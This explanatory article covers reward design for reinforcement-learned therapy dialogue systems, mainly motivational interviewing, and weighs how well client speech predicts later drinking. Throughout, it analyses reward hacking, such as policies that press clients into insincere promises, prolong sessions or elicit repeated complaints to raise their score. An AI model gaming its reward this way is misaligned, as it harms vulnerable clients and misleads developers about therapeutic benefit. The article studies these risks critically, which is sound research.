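# Reward design for therapy dialogue systems: scoring client responses and the risks of proxy rewards

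## Background: therapy conversation and learning from reward

A therapy dialogue system is a program that holds a counselling conversation with a person, by text or by voice. Developers have built such programs to help people drink less, stop smoking or exercise more. Some follow a script. Others choose how to respond using a rule learned through reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program tries different actions, receives a numerical score (the reward) for what follows, and then takes the actions that scored well more often.

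Designers have to decide what earns the reward. The outcome the therapy aims for, such as less drinking, shows only later and outside the conversation. Designers therefore tend to score something they can observe immediately, and the most readily available signal is what the client (the person receiving the therapy or health advice) says. Motivational interviewing suits this kind of scoring because its researchers were already sorting and counting client statements before anyone thought of using them to reward a machine.

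### Motivational interviewing

Motivational interviewing (MI) is a counselling method that helps people resolve ambivalence, or mixed feelings, about changing a behaviour. For example, a man who keeps drinking though he knows it harms him may be sincere both when he says he should stop and when he says he likes it. The Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration's *Motivational Interviewing as a Counseling Style* (2019), a US government guide for addiction counsellors, describes ambivalence as a normal part of changing, not a form of denial. A counsellor who argues for change tends to push the client into arguing against it, so the MI counsellor mostly asks open questions, reflects back what the client has said, and lets the client make the case for change. Client statements in favour of changing the behaviour are called change talk, and statements in favour of keeping it are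 called sustain talk.

A session has four phases. Engaging builds a working relationship, focusing settles which behaviour to discuss, evoking draws out the client's own reasons for change, and planning turns those reasons into steps. The invented exchange below covers all four in ten lines, far faster than a real session would.

| Line | Speaker | Words | Label | Phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Counsellor | "What brings you in?" | Open question | Engaging |
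| 2 | Client | "My sister made the appointment. She thinks I drink too much." | Neutral; neutral | Engaging |
| 3 | Counsellor | "Your sister is worried. Shall we talk about the drinking, or does something else matter more today?" | Reflection; question | Focusing |
| 4 | Client | "We can talk about it. A few beers are how I get to sleep, though." | Neutral; sustain talk (reason) | Focusing |
| 5 | Counsellor | "Beer gets you to sleep. How are the mornings?" | Reflection; open question | Evoking |
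| 6 | Client | "I'm no use to my son the morning after." | Change talk (reason) | Evoking |
| 7 | Counsellor | "You'd like him to have you at your best." | Reflection | Evoking |
| 8 | Client | "I want to cut down. I don't think I can, though." | Change talk (desire); sustain talk (ability) | Evoking |
| 9 | Counsellor | "What would a small first step look like?" | Open question | Planning |
| 10 | Client | "I'll keep weeknights dry this week." | Change talk (commitment) | Planning |

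A supervisor might object to line 9. The client has just doubted that he can cut down, and the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration warns counsellors against moving to planning while a client still voices that much sustain talk. Its guide also treats the phases as overlapping processes rather than steps in a fixed order. *From Persuasion to Partnership*, an article on MI for vets, likewise describes tasks that a practitioner returns to as the client shifts. A reward designer may add a phase bonus, which rewards reaching or acting in a later phase. Such a bonus assumes that the phases follow a fixed order, and it would have rewarded the counsellor in line 9 for moving to planning too soon.

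The labels in the table follow *Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC) 2.5*, a manual by Houck, Moyers and colleagues for coding recorded sessions. Coders go through each recording three times. First they listen without stopping and give seven overall ratings on a five-point scale, six for the counsellor (including empathy) and one for the client. Next they divide the talk into utterances, each a single thought, so one turn can have two labels. On the third pass they give every utterance a code. Before the first pass, someone must specify the target behaviour and the direction of change, here drinking less, so that coders can tell whether a statement is for or against change.

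Client statements about the target fall into seven kinds: commitment, reason, desire, ability, need, taking steps, and "other". Each takes a plus sign if it favours change and a minus sign if it favours the status quo. Everything else is neutral, including questions, distant history and plain reports. A client who says he drank on Monday, Wednesday and Friday has made a neutral report; if he adds "instead of every day", the utterance becomes change talk. Coders then add up the pluses and minuses. The usual summary is the percentage of change talk:

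change talk ÷ (change talk + sustain talk) × 100

The client above produced three utterances of change talk, two of sustain talk and three neutral ones. The calculation excludes the neutral utterances, so his figure is 3 ÷ 5, or 60 per cent.

Two features of this scheme matter when its codes are used as rewards. First, it ignores how strong a statement is. An earlier version, *Revision for Client Language Coding* (2008), had already made strength ratings optional because of reliability problems, and Houck and colleagues removed them, so "one thing I could try" and "I am going to stop" each count as one commitment. Second, a small difference in wording can decide whether an utterance counts for or against change. In the manual, "I must get help" is sustain talk because it expresses doubt about the client's ability, while "I really must get help if I'm going to stop" is change talk because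 it expresses need. Human coders settle such cases from context. A program that replaces them has to do the same, and if it confuses the two categories, it reverses the reward.

### Learning from reward

Suppose a program acts as the counsellor. At each turn it has a state, which is the information on record when it chooses what to do, perhaps the current phase and the last few labels. After line 4 the state might be "focusing; the client has just given a reason to drink". The program then takes an action, such as a reflection or an open question, and the client's answer determines the reward. Say the designer gives one point for each utterance of change talk, deducts one for each utterance of sustain talk and ignores the rest. The client's five turns then score 0, −1, +1, 0 and +1. Line 8 scores 0 because the wish and the doubt cancel out.

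The rule that links states to actions is the policy. It may be a matter of chances: in the state after line 4, reflect seven times in ten and ask a question the other three. Training adjusts those chances so as to raise the return, which is the sum of rewards over the whole conversation. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, write the return in its standard form, as a discounted sum:

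G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward after the first action, r₁ the reward after the second, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 1, every turn counts equally and the exchange has a return of 1. With γ = 0.9, the return is −0.9 + 0.81 + 0.656, or about 0.57. With γ = 0.5, it is about −0.19, which is worse than the zero that a chat about football would have earned. Heavy discounting gives this fairly good session a negative return because the reason to drink came early and the promise came last.

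Unlike the coders' percentage, a summed return also depends on the conversation's length. If the conversation ran twice as long with the same mix of talk, the percentage would stay at 60 but the undiscounted return would double. A policy trained on the sum therefore gets more reward by prolonging a mildly favourable conversation.

The same question can draw different answers from different clients, so one conversation is weak evidence of how good a policy is. The goal of training is therefore to raise the value of the policy, J(π), which is the average return over the conversations that the policy π would produce. Training works by trial and error over a great many conversations, and some of the trials will inevitably be poor counselling.

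### Choosing a dialogue act, then wording it

Most designs of this kind learn to pick a dialogue act rather than write sentences. A dialogue act is a label for what an utterance does, such as asking for information or reflecting a feeling, and the component that picks it is called the dialogue manager. Frampton and Lemon (2009), in *Recent research advances in Reinforcement Learning in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, surveyed a decade of dialogue managers trained by reward, mostly for tasks such as finding a flight or a train. The managers' states recorded which details the caller had already given, and their actions included asking for a destination and presenting the options. The reward usually combined task completion with the length of the call, with weights that designers set "in a fairly ad hoc manner". Since real callers could not reasonably be asked to sit through a system's trial and error,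 many researchers trained the manager with a simulated caller, and the two exchanged dialogue acts instead of full sentences.

Early MI systems used dialogue acts but did not learn. In *An Intelligent Conversational Agent for Promoting Long-term Health Behavior Change*, Schulman, Bickmore and Sidner described each client statement by its direction (for or against change), its category and its topic, and wrote rules for the counsellor act that should follow. They also had to write more than 400 paired utterances for a programme on exercise, and another 600 to extend it to fruit and vegetables.

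Later systems use language models to word their replies. *StoryMI* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates simulated sessions. One component classifies the client's latest utterance as change, sustain or neutral and selects a code for the counsellor's reply, typically a reflection after change talk and an open question after sustain talk. A language model then writes a reply that fits the code. *Structured Large Language Model Workflows for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change* (Shenoi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that also checks the phase of the conversation before each reply. It starts in engaging, moves forward when a language model judges that the current phase's goals have been met, and returns from planning to evoking if the client starts to redefine the goal. It then plans and words its reply. In both systems, written instructions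 govern the choice of reply. Galland and colleagues, whose work the next section discusses, instead used reward to train a system to make that choice.

The division keeps the learning problem small, because learning to choose among a dozen acts by trial and error takes far fewer conversations than learning to choose among all possible English sentences. It also limits the damage a bad reward can do. If the designer doesn't train the language model on the reward, the policy may learn to ask too many leading questions, but it cannot learn new and more manipulative ways of phrasing them.

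### Why the outcome is seldom the reward

A flight-booking system finishes its job before the caller hangs up. Even so, the designers of one early system that Frampton and Lemon discuss counted a call as a success once the caller had heard any flight details, assuming they were the right ones. In therapy, the outcome comes later. For the client in the table, it is how much he drinks over the following months. Somebody has to contact him to find out, which costs money, and he may not answer, or may not answer truthfully. If clients who have gone back to heavy drinking are the most likely to ignore the call, the missing answers will also make the system look more effective than it is.

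Even if an outcome score is available months later, it is a single number for the whole conversation, so it doesn't show which lines helped and which did harm. Reinforcement learning can handle delayed rewards in principle, but it needs more conversations to find the pattern when the delay is longer and more happens in between, such as a new job or a divorce. A simulated client, a program that plays the client, can easily supply more conversations, but it has no life after the conversation in which to measure a long-term outcome.

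Developers therefore use a proxy reward, a measurable reward that stands in for the outcome they want. The practice extends well beyond therapy. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of how language models exploit their rewards, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) note that developers train on proxies because people's true preferences are expensive to collect, noisy and hard to observe.

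### How a proxy reward goes wrong

Wang and colleagues write the true objective as r*(x, y) and the proxy as r̃(x, y), where x is the situation and y the system's output. Reward misspecification, a mismatch between what the reward encourages and what its designers want, occurs whenever r̃ ranks outputs differently from r*. Suppose one reply to the client in line 6 leads him to say an honest "I don't think I can", which the counsellor can work with, while another leads him to say "I want to cut down" only because he wants to go home. The second reply scores more points. If the first would have led to less drinking, the reward is misspecified, even if its design seemed sensible.

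The survey attributes such errors to compressing many things that matter into a single score, so that quite different behaviours get the same number. For example, a sincere promise and a polite one both earn one point, so training does not favour whichever is harder to obtain.

Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without improving the intended outcome, or while harming it. A policy that asked "What's another good reason to cut down?" five times in a row might score five points, compared with one for the exchange in the table, while teaching the client only how to get through the session. This requires no intent to deceive, because training reinforces whatever behavior scores well.

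Reward misspecification, over-optimisation and reward hacking are different things, though writers often use the last two terms almost interchangeably. Misspecification is a fault in the reward and exists before training starts. Over-optimisation is training past the point where a higher proxy reward still brings better results. Reward hacking is the trained system's resulting behaviour. The general principle is Goodhart's law, which Skalse and colleagues trace to a 1975 work by Goodhart: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Wang and colleagues explain how this happens with learned rewards. Early in training, outputs with high scores tend to be good. Stronger optimisation then moves the system towards unusual outputs that were rare in the examples used to learn the reward, and superficial signs of quality dominate the scores of these outputs.

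The true reward can fall abruptly. In experiments that Skalse and colleagues review, it first rose along with the proxy and then collapsed while the proxy kept rising, so a team that watched only the proxy would have seen steady progress.

Skalse and colleagues also gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

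J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Moving from π to π′ therefore raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the owner rewards only the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is safe, because a set of rooms with a higher score is never worth less to her than a set with a lower score. If she rewards only the attic, the proxy is hackable, because the attic alone scores 1 and the other two rooms together score 0, though they are worth twice as much. A proxy that rewards all three rooms equally can be safe even when their true values differ. It is safe if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but not if the kitchen is worth 3, since the robot would then choose the attic and the bedroom (2 points, worth 2.5) over the kitchen (1 point, worth 3).

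Roughly, a designer can leave things out of a reward as long as everything omitted, taken together, matters no more than any single thing the reward includes. A reward for change talk does poorly by that standard because it omits trust, honesty and whether the client comes back. Few clinicians would say that these together matter less than one client statement in favour of change.

If a system can adopt any policy, including stochastic ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives all policies the same value. Safe and useful proxies do exist when the set of available policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is conservative, because a proxy counts as hackable if any change of policy would raise the proxy reward while lowering the true one, even if training would never find that change.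 Practically every reward for client speech is hackable by this definition, so it is a poor way to choose between them.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) raised this objection in *Correlated Proxies* and offered a definition closer to how people come to trust a proxy. Designers picture ordinary behaviour and choose a measure that tracks the goal within it. In road traffic, for example, higher average speed usually goes with shorter journey times. They therefore define a proxy as a reward that correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that some base policy produces, such as normal human driving. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than under the base policy. They found this pattern in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose regulation, and in a language model trained on human feedback.

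For motivational interviewing, the natural base policy is ordinary counselling by trained people. A system that elicits a lot of change talk has therefore hacked its reward if its clients end up drinking more than a human counsellor's clients would have. The research on client speech and outcomes, which a later section weighs, provides only limited evidence about a trained system, because its correlations were observed under this base policy, with counsellors who were not rewarded for eliciting change talk.

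## Reward values for what the client says

Galland, Pelachaud and Pecune (2025), in *Tailored Conversations beyond LLMs*, trained an MI system with a reward based on what the client says, and they published every reward value. Its conversations are about smoking, alcohol or lack of exercise, and it is intended for people waiting for a human therapist.

### How the system chooses what to do

At each turn, the dialogue manager picks one of 13 counsellor acts. Eight serve the task: asking for information, asking about current emotions, asking for consent or validation, reflecting, inviting a shift in outlook, giving medical education, planning with the client, and giving a solution. The other five are social: empathic reactions, encouragement, reassurance that an experience is normal, greetings and farewells, and backchannels (signs of listening, such as "mm-hm"). A language model then writes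 a sentence that performs the chosen act.

When the client answers, a language model sorts the answer into one of nine client acts. Two of these, "changing unhealthy behaviour" and "sustaining unhealthy behaviour", correspond to change talk and sustain talk. The others are sharing positive feelings, sharing negative feelings, sharing personal information, reaching a realisation, asking for medical information, greeting or closing, and backchannelling.

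The manager works on two levels. Every three turns, a master policy selects one of six sub-policies, which picks the counsellor acts until the next selection. Each sub-policy is meant to handle one phase of MI, so that the master policy controls when the conversation moves from, say, engaging to focusing. However, there are more sub-policies than phases, and Galland and colleagues matched the two after training by checking which acts each sub-policy used most. One covered engaging and focusing, another focusing and planning, and a third evoking.

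The two levels also receive different information. A sub-policy receives the last counsellor act, the last client act, the turn number and a numerical summary of the last three utterances. The master policy receives only three counts: how often the client has shared personal information, expressed a feeling and come to a new perspective. These counts leave out change talk and sustain talk, so the master policy's input can be the same for a client who has defended his drinking six times and one who never has.

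The system trained on conversations with a simulated client, which had one of three profiles: open to change, resistant to change, or "receptive", with little motivation at first and more as the session went on. Training ran for 41 rounds of 455 conversations, about 18,700 in total. In each round the researchers picked one profile, trained the sub-policies while holding the master policy fixed, and then trained the master policy while holding the sub-policies fixed. They also used meta-learning to adjust the master policy so that a little extra training would fit it to any of the three profiles. A conversation ended when the system chose a closing act or after 40 turns.

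### The reward table

The values below come from the 2025 paper. *DREAM*, the later journal version (Galland, Pelachaud and Pecune, 2026), specifies more precisely when each one applies.

| What the client does | When it counts | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Speaks in favour of change | At any time | +5 |
| Speaks in favour of the status quo | At any time | −5 |
| Expresses a positive or negative feeling | Engaging: until the client has expressed two feelings | +50 |
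| Shares personal information | Focusing: after two feelings, until the client has shared two pieces of information | +100 |
| Voices a realisation or new perspective | Evoking: after two pieces of information, until the client has voiced two realisations | +150 |
| Plans a change | Planning: after all of the above | +200 |

The last four rows are phase bonuses. The 2025 paper attached the two largest bonuses to "evoking-related" and "planning-related" dialogue acts without specifying whether these were the client's acts or the counsellor's. This matters because "planning with the patient" is one of the counsellor's 13 acts. If that act had earned 200 points, the policy could have collected them by proposing plans, whatever the client thought of the plans. In the 2026 article, both rewards depend on the client.

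It is unclear which client act triggers the last reward, because none of the nine is called planning. The closest is "changing unhealthy behaviour". If that act triggers it, the same sentence, "I'll keep weeknights dry", earns 5 points early in a session and at least 200 late in it.

The drinker in the ten-line exchange above would score very little on this table. His opening remark about his sister is personal information, but it earns nothing because he hasn't yet expressed two feelings. His remark about a beer at bedtime loses 5 points. "I'm no use to my son the morning after" earns 5 if the program labels it change talk, or 50 if it labels it a negative feeling. His next reply contains both a wish to cut down and a doubt that he can, so a program that gives each reply one label has to add or deduct 5. His promise about weeknights adds 5. If the remark about his son counts as change talk,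 the session ends on 10 points or 0, with no phase bonus. A counsellor who had opened by asking twice how he felt about being there, and heard "annoyed" and then "tired", would have had 100 points from those two answers.

Galland and colleagues describe the reward as an estimate of therapeutic success. They justify the ±5 by citing meta-analyses that link client speech to later behaviour, which the next section examines. The phase bonuses are meant to guide the conversation through MI's phases. Later bonuses are larger because later goals are harder to reach, and the bonuses exceed the reward for change talk for the same reason. The researchers chose the exact values by trial and error, seeking to balance stable learning with the goals of the therapy.

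The cited outcome research therefore supports only the two smallest values in the table. The other four are based on a theory of how a session should unfold and on how hard each step is to reach. Giving harder steps larger rewards makes sense for training a program, since a rare event with a small reward would barely affect what it learns. But the difficulty of reaching a step is no reason to think that a client's making a plan helps his health four times as much as his saying that he feels tired.

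### What the improvement measures

For comparison, Galland and colleagues used the same reward to score conversations by Mistral's Nemo Instruct, a general-purpose language model. It had written instructions on MI and the client's problem, but no dialogue manager.

| System | Mean reward per conversation (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Prompted language model | 235 ± 106 |
| Dialogue manager without meta-learning | 233 ± 106 |
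| Dialogue manager without the two levels | 290 ± 169 |
| Full dialogue manager | 394 ± 132 |

The full system's lead over the prompted model is large but statistically uncertain. The paper reports p < .1, meaning a gap this large would occur less than one time in ten if the two systems were equally good, while the usual threshold is one in twenty. The team ran only five evaluation conversations with each client profile after each round of training, which they say partly explains the wide swings in the results. In the 2026 article, they add that the figures come from a single training run because repeating it was too expensive, so a second run from a different random start could have ended higher or lower.

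In the reward table, two feelings and two pieces of information are worth 300 points, and a first realisation brings the total to 450. A mean of 394 would fit a typical session that gets through focusing and about as far as the first realisation, while 235 would fit one that stalls in focusing. These means may not reflect a typical session, because a few sessions with several plans would raise them. Even so, 394 is well short of the 1,000 points a client would earn with two acts in every phase.

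The more serious limitation is that success was measured by the same reward used in training. The dialogue manager had thousands of conversations in which to learn to raise it, and the prompted model had none. A higher score shows that the training worked. If the designers had offered 200 points each time the client mentioned football, a trained system would probably have beaten the prompted model on that measure too. The score doesn't measure outcomes, which a simulated client doesn't have. Galland and colleagues list the hand-written reward as a limitation and warn that it exposes the system to reward hacking.

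### The test with human participants

The team has since tested the system on people. They first presented the study at a conference in Berlin in September 2025, according to *Lucie Galland*, the first author's page at ISIR, her robotics institute in Paris. The 2026 article gives the results in detail. The 56 participants were healthy French-speaking adults aged 18 to 45, who received about $13 an hour. Each talked aloud with an animated character about exercise, smoking or drinking. The dialogue manager chose the character's acts for 27 of them, and a prompted language model ran the whole conversation for the other 29.

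Participants who had the dialogue manager reported more rapport with the character, 3.42 against 2.95 on a five-point scale (p = .04). The two groups did not differ significantly in their questionnaire ratings of how well the character had practised MI (p = .51), or in how they weighed the pros and cons of change after the conversation, after adjusting for their earlier answers (p = .36). Galland and colleagues see a trend towards the system helping some client profiles more than others, but the evidence is weak (p = .14). Only about 16 of the 56 participants had a profile other than "open to change", and they were split between two profiles and two versions of the system.

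Some individual answers are more revealing than the totals. Participants rated the character with the dialogue manager as much warmer (3.89 against 2.85 out of five) and better at helping them recognise a need to change (2.96 against 2.24 out of four). They also said it did more to push them forward when they no longer wanted to talk (2.63 against 2.03) and focused more on their weakness (2.19 against 1.62). The MI questionnaire counts the last two against the counsellor, so the good and bad ratings largely cancelled out. That questionnaire has 16 questions, so a few differences could be due to chance. Still, a reward for feelings first and progress afterwards would be expected to produce roughly this kind of counsellor, one who is warm and also pushes.

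*Virtual Agent for Real-Time Motivational Interviewing by Integrating Adaptive Nonverbal Behavior* (Galland, Younsi and colleagues, 2025) describes the dialogue manager as "validated through user testing". That description is fair for rapport, but nobody followed the participants to see whether they exercised more, and only about six of them had talked about alcohol and three about smoking. The same laboratory has also applied the approach to simulated group sessions in *A Reinforcement Learning-Based Facilitator for Simulated Group Motivational Interviewing* (Abulimiti, Maraev and colleagues, 2026).

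### A reward for talking about oneself

A designer can also reward a client for opening up, whatever the client says about change. *DeepSAGE* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2026) does this for the first session of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a treatment that works on the links between a person's thoughts, feelings and behaviour. It divides the session's fairly standard agenda into eleven stages, from greeting and mood check through problems and homework to feedback.

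The learned policy has less to decide here than in the MI system. A separate component checks each client reply against a written goal for the current stage and moves the session on when the match is good enough, or when the stage has used up its allowance of turns. Until then, the policy picks one of seven intentions, such as clarifying, giving support or identifying feelings, and a language model words the reply. The reward at each turn is

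R = α × Rel + (1 − α) × SDC − λ × T

Rel, for relevance, scores the counsellor's reply. It adds the probability that the reply follows from what the client just said to the probability that the reply implies the stage's goal. A model that judges whether one statement follows from another estimates both probabilities. SDC, the self-disclosure count, scores the client. It goes up with first-person pronouns and mentions of personally meaningful things such as family, work or past experiences, and the designers scale it to between 0 and 1. T is the number of turns spent in the stage so far. Zhang and colleagues set α at 0.5 and λ at 0.001.

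The self-disclosure count gives a high score to "I'm no use to my son the morning after" because it uses "I" and "my" and mentions a son. It gives a low score to "Drinking is ruining everything", which has no personal pronoun and mentions no relative, though a counsellor might learn as much from it. The count also rises when a client makes the same complaint about his boss for the fifth time. Zhang and colleagues cite psychological research linking pronouns and personal detail to openness, but, as with change talk, a link found in ordinary conversation may not hold once a system is trained to raise the count.

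A different weakness of the relevance score is that a counsellor who repeats the client's words is likely to score well. For example, "You feel alone" follows from "I feel alone" more surely than most other replies would. The policy can exploit this only indirectly, because it chooses among seven intentions and does not control the wording.

The penalty for long stages is too small to have much effect. Ten turns in one stage incur a total penalty of 0.055 points, while a single reply full of self-disclosure earns 0.5. On these numbers, the policy gets more reward by keeping a talkative client in a stage, until the turn allowance stops it by capping the whole session at 67 turns. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of such stalling. Among the systems they tested that follow the stages, theirs best balanced meeting the stages' goals with keeping the session short.

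The evaluation compared DeepSAGE with six alternatives, averaging results across 100 simulated sessions in which GPT-4o-mini played both counsellor and client. One of the four measures was the self-disclosure count, so the finding that DeepSAGE made clients more open is circular in the same way as the MI result. Another measure, the length of the client's replies, is likely to rise with that count, since people who say more tend to use more pronouns.

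A third measure is not part of the reward, which makes it a more independent check. An emotion-recognition model estimates the client's distress, and the measure is the starting level minus the lowest level reached at any point in the session. This can overstate relief, because a client who calms down in the middle and leaves in despair still counts as relieved. The measure also can never show that a session made someone worse. Six mental-health experts rated it using excerpts, and 61.7 per cent of their ratings judged it at least moderately suitable as a sign of progress. Zhang and colleagues state that their results concern the control of dialogue and do not show clinical effectiveness.

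### A reward for the counsellor's reasoning

In *MIThinker*, Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) removed the client's response from the reward. They trained a small language model to write down what a good MI counsellor might be thinking before each reply: what the client believes, wants, intends and feels, how far the client trusts the counsellor, and which MI strategy fits. A larger model, which they did not train, reads this private note and writes the reply.

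Counsellors don't leave a record of their thoughts, so the team had to reconstruct them. They took 110 high-quality sessions from a public collection of MI transcripts and asked a strong language model to infer the reasoning behind each of the counsellor's replies. They kept an inferred thought if it helped a model produce a reply closer to the counsellor's real words than the same model produced without it. Otherwise, the model criticised and rewrote the thought, up to five times. This produced 31,444 reference thoughts for 2,322 counsellor replies. MI experts checked a sample of 60 and, on average, judged more than 70 per cent of the assessments in them accurate.

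The small model first learned to imitate the reference thoughts. Reinforcement learning came second, with a reward that adds three parts:

- a format score, for covering every aspect of the client's state of mind and giving a reason for the strategy;
- an alignment score, for agreeing with the reference thoughts about the client and the strategy;
- a reasonableness score, from a general-purpose reward model that other researchers had trained on people's preferences.

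This scheme does not reward pressing a client for promises, because the reward does not depend on what the client says next. The risk is instead poor reasoning, since a note can fill in every heading and match what counsellors usually think at such a moment but still misjudge the particular client. The references are also a language model's guesses about human thinking, and experts judged a fair share of them wrong.

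Yang and colleagues judged the system by how the counsellor behaved in conversations with a simulated client. They used standard MI measures, such as the ratio of reflections to questions and the share of replies consistent with MI. The table shows their results with GPT-4o writing the replies, alongside results for human counsellors in high-quality sessions.

| Measure | GPT-4o with basic MI instructions | With the small model after imitation | After imitation and reward | Human counsellors |
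|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflections per question | 0.28 | 1.11 | 1.17 | 1.28 |
| Replies consistent with MI | 84.3% | 93.1% | 94.7% | 82.4% |
| Open questions, as a share of questions | 91.7% | 82.3% | 72.1% | 52.1% |
| Complex reflections, as a share of reflections | 18.9% | 74.1% | 63.1% | 51.4% |

Most of the improvement came from imitation, before any reward was used. Training with the reward then raised the first two measures slightly and lowered the last two. Lower figures on those two are worse by the usual MI standards, but they brought the system closer to what good human counsellors do. The reward was based on private notes and the evaluation on spoken replies, so the test is less circular than the simulated tests of the MI dialogue manager and DeepSAGE. It still doesn't measure whether the system's conduct helped anyone.

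### Client responses and counsellor conduct compared

| Design | What earns the reward | Who has to produce it | How it could be earned without benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galland and colleagues, change and sustain talk | Speaking for change and avoiding speaking against it | The client | The client agrees in order to get away, or keeps his doubts to himself |
| Galland and colleagues, phase bonuses | Two feelings, two pieces of information and two realisations, then plans | The client | The client answers routine questions about his mood and names a plan he won't carry out |
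| Zhang and colleagues, self-disclosure | First-person pronouns and personal details | The client | The client goes over the same complaint again |
| Zhang and colleagues, relevance | Replies that follow from the client's words and imply the stage's goal | The counsellor | The counsellor repeats what the client said |
| Yang and colleagues, reasoning | Complete, plausible notes that agree with the references | The model that thinks for the counsellor | The note follows the usual pattern and misreads this client |

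A clear advantage of rewarding client responses is that a counsellor who follows the method correctly but leaves the client unmoved gets no credit. But the counsellor is supposed to let the client speak freely, and a policy rewarded for what the client says will learn to steer it. The deduction for sustain talk adds to the pressure, since a client who honestly explains why he drinks lowers the score.

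Rewarding the counsellor's conduct removes the incentive to get clients to say particular things, because a counsellor can reflect well with a resistant client as well as a willing one. However, a session that helped the client can score the same as one in which the counsellor only followed good practice. The reward also depends on motivational interviewing's account of good practice being right for that client.

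DeepSAGE's formula adds both kinds of reward together, so one can make up for a lack of the other. With α at 0.5, a reply that scores 0.5 for relevance and gets the full reward for the client's self-disclosure receives 0.75 before the turn penalty, the same as a reply that scores 1.5 for relevance and draws no self-disclosure.

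## How well client speech predicts outcomes

Galland and colleagues' reward adds 5 points when a client speaks in favour of change (change talk) and deducts 5 when he speaks against it (sustain talk). Equal values make sense only if change talk predicts a good outcome as strongly as sustain talk predicts a bad one. MI researchers have studied both links for more than twenty years. They use coders' counts of each kind of talk in recorded sessions and ask clients weeks or months later how much they are drinking. They then calculate a correlation (r), a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely the count and later drinking move together. A correlation near 0 means the count is little help in predicting drinking.

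### What the pooled studies found

Most studies of this kind have fewer than a hundred clients, so the best evidence comes from meta-analyses, which pool many studies and give the larger ones more weight. Magill, Gaume and colleagues (2014), in *The Technical Hypothesis of Motivational Interviewing*, pooled 12 studies with 1,004 participants, mostly adult drinkers. Magill, Apodaca and colleagues (2018), in *A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process*, pooled 36 studies with 3,025 participants. They also asked the original researchers for their correlations, published or not, and got them for 34 of the 36 studies. This guards against reporting bias, because researchers are more likely to report a link than a failure to find one.

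A third analysis, *Do what you say and say what you are going to do* (Magill, Bernstein and colleagues, 2018), used 13 studies with 1,556 participants that counted each kind of client statement separately, such as reasons and commitments. The table gives the main results of all three analyses. A positive figure means that more of that kind of talk was associated with more drinking, drug use or other problem behaviour afterwards. The 2014 review scored outcomes in the opposite direction, so the table reverses the signs of its results.

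| What the coders measured | 2014 review | 2018 review | Analysis by kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of change talk | −.06 (not significant) | about 0 (not significant) | .03 (not significant) |
| Amount of sustain talk | .24 | .19 | .20 |
| Balance of the two | −.12 | −.16 | −.17 |

In the two later analyses, "balance" is the proportion of change talk, which coders report as a percentage. In the 2014 analysis, it is a mixture of measures, mostly the average strength of clients' commitments.

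Sustain talk predicted worse outcomes in all three analyses, and a balance in favour of change predicted better ones. The amount of change talk did not predict outcomes. The 2018 estimate for it is fairly precise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −.06 to .06, so the studies probably did not miss a link large enough to be useful.

Many of the same studies appear in more than one of these analyses, so the three results are not independent confirmations. A different team, Pace, Dembe and colleagues (2017), pooled 19 studies with 2,614 participants in *A multivariate meta-analysis of motivational interviewing process and outcome*. They also found a significant link with outcomes for sustain talk but not for change talk, and they also drew on a fairly small literature.

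In the 2018 review, the correlation between the proportion of change talk and later problem behaviour varied considerably across studies, from −.70 in a group of 30 college drinkers to .11 in a study of 33 people taking medication. In three-quarters of the samples, participants had not sought treatment, and the typical session lasted about 40 minutes. Galland and colleagues' system is for people waiting to see a therapist, who presumably do want treatment. The review found a similar link in people who had sought treatment and those who had not, although it included far fewer treatment seekers.

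### Promises, reasons and strength of feeling

Change talk may predict outcomes poorly because the total combines different kinds of statement. Magill, Bernstein and colleagues tested whether some kinds predict better than others. For each of the seven kinds in the coding manual, they calculated one correlation for change talk, one for sustain talk and one for the proportion.

Six of the 21 correlations were significant in the direction that MI theory predicts. Four were for sustain talk (reasons, desire, ability and "other") and two were for proportions (reasons and "other"). None of the seven kinds of change talk predicted improvement, not even commitment. "Other" change talk, such as a client's remark that he could quit if he had a month on a desert island, was associated with slightly more addictive behaviour (r = .07), but that result disappeared when the researchers left out any one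 of several studies. On this evidence, the drinker's promise not to drink on weeknights, in the earlier ten-line exchange, doesn't help his counsellor predict how much he will drink.

Clients may be saying what they think the counsellor wants to hear, which MI's founders call dubious change talk. Sustain talk is less likely to be insincere, since a client has little to gain by pretending to want to keep drinking. Rewarding change talk therefore rewards the statements that clients have most reason to fake.

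Another explanation is that the counts leave out the strength of clients' statements. In an influential 2003 study by Amrhein and colleagues, cited by Magill, Bernstein and colleagues, the strength of clients' commitments late in the session predicted their drug use a year later, but the number of commitments did not. Few later studies have measured strength.

*Impact of Computer-Mediated Versus Face-to-Face Motivational-Type Interviews on Participants' Language* (Llanes, Amastae and colleagues, 2025) found almost no relation between the strength of students' commitment in an interview and how often they later used cannabis, after accounting for earlier use (r = .03, p = .57). The researchers interviewed 150 university students who had mixed feelings about using cannabis, half in person and half by text chat. Coders rated every statement from −5 (strongly for using) to +5 (strongly against),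 and 112 of the students reported their cannabis use two months later.

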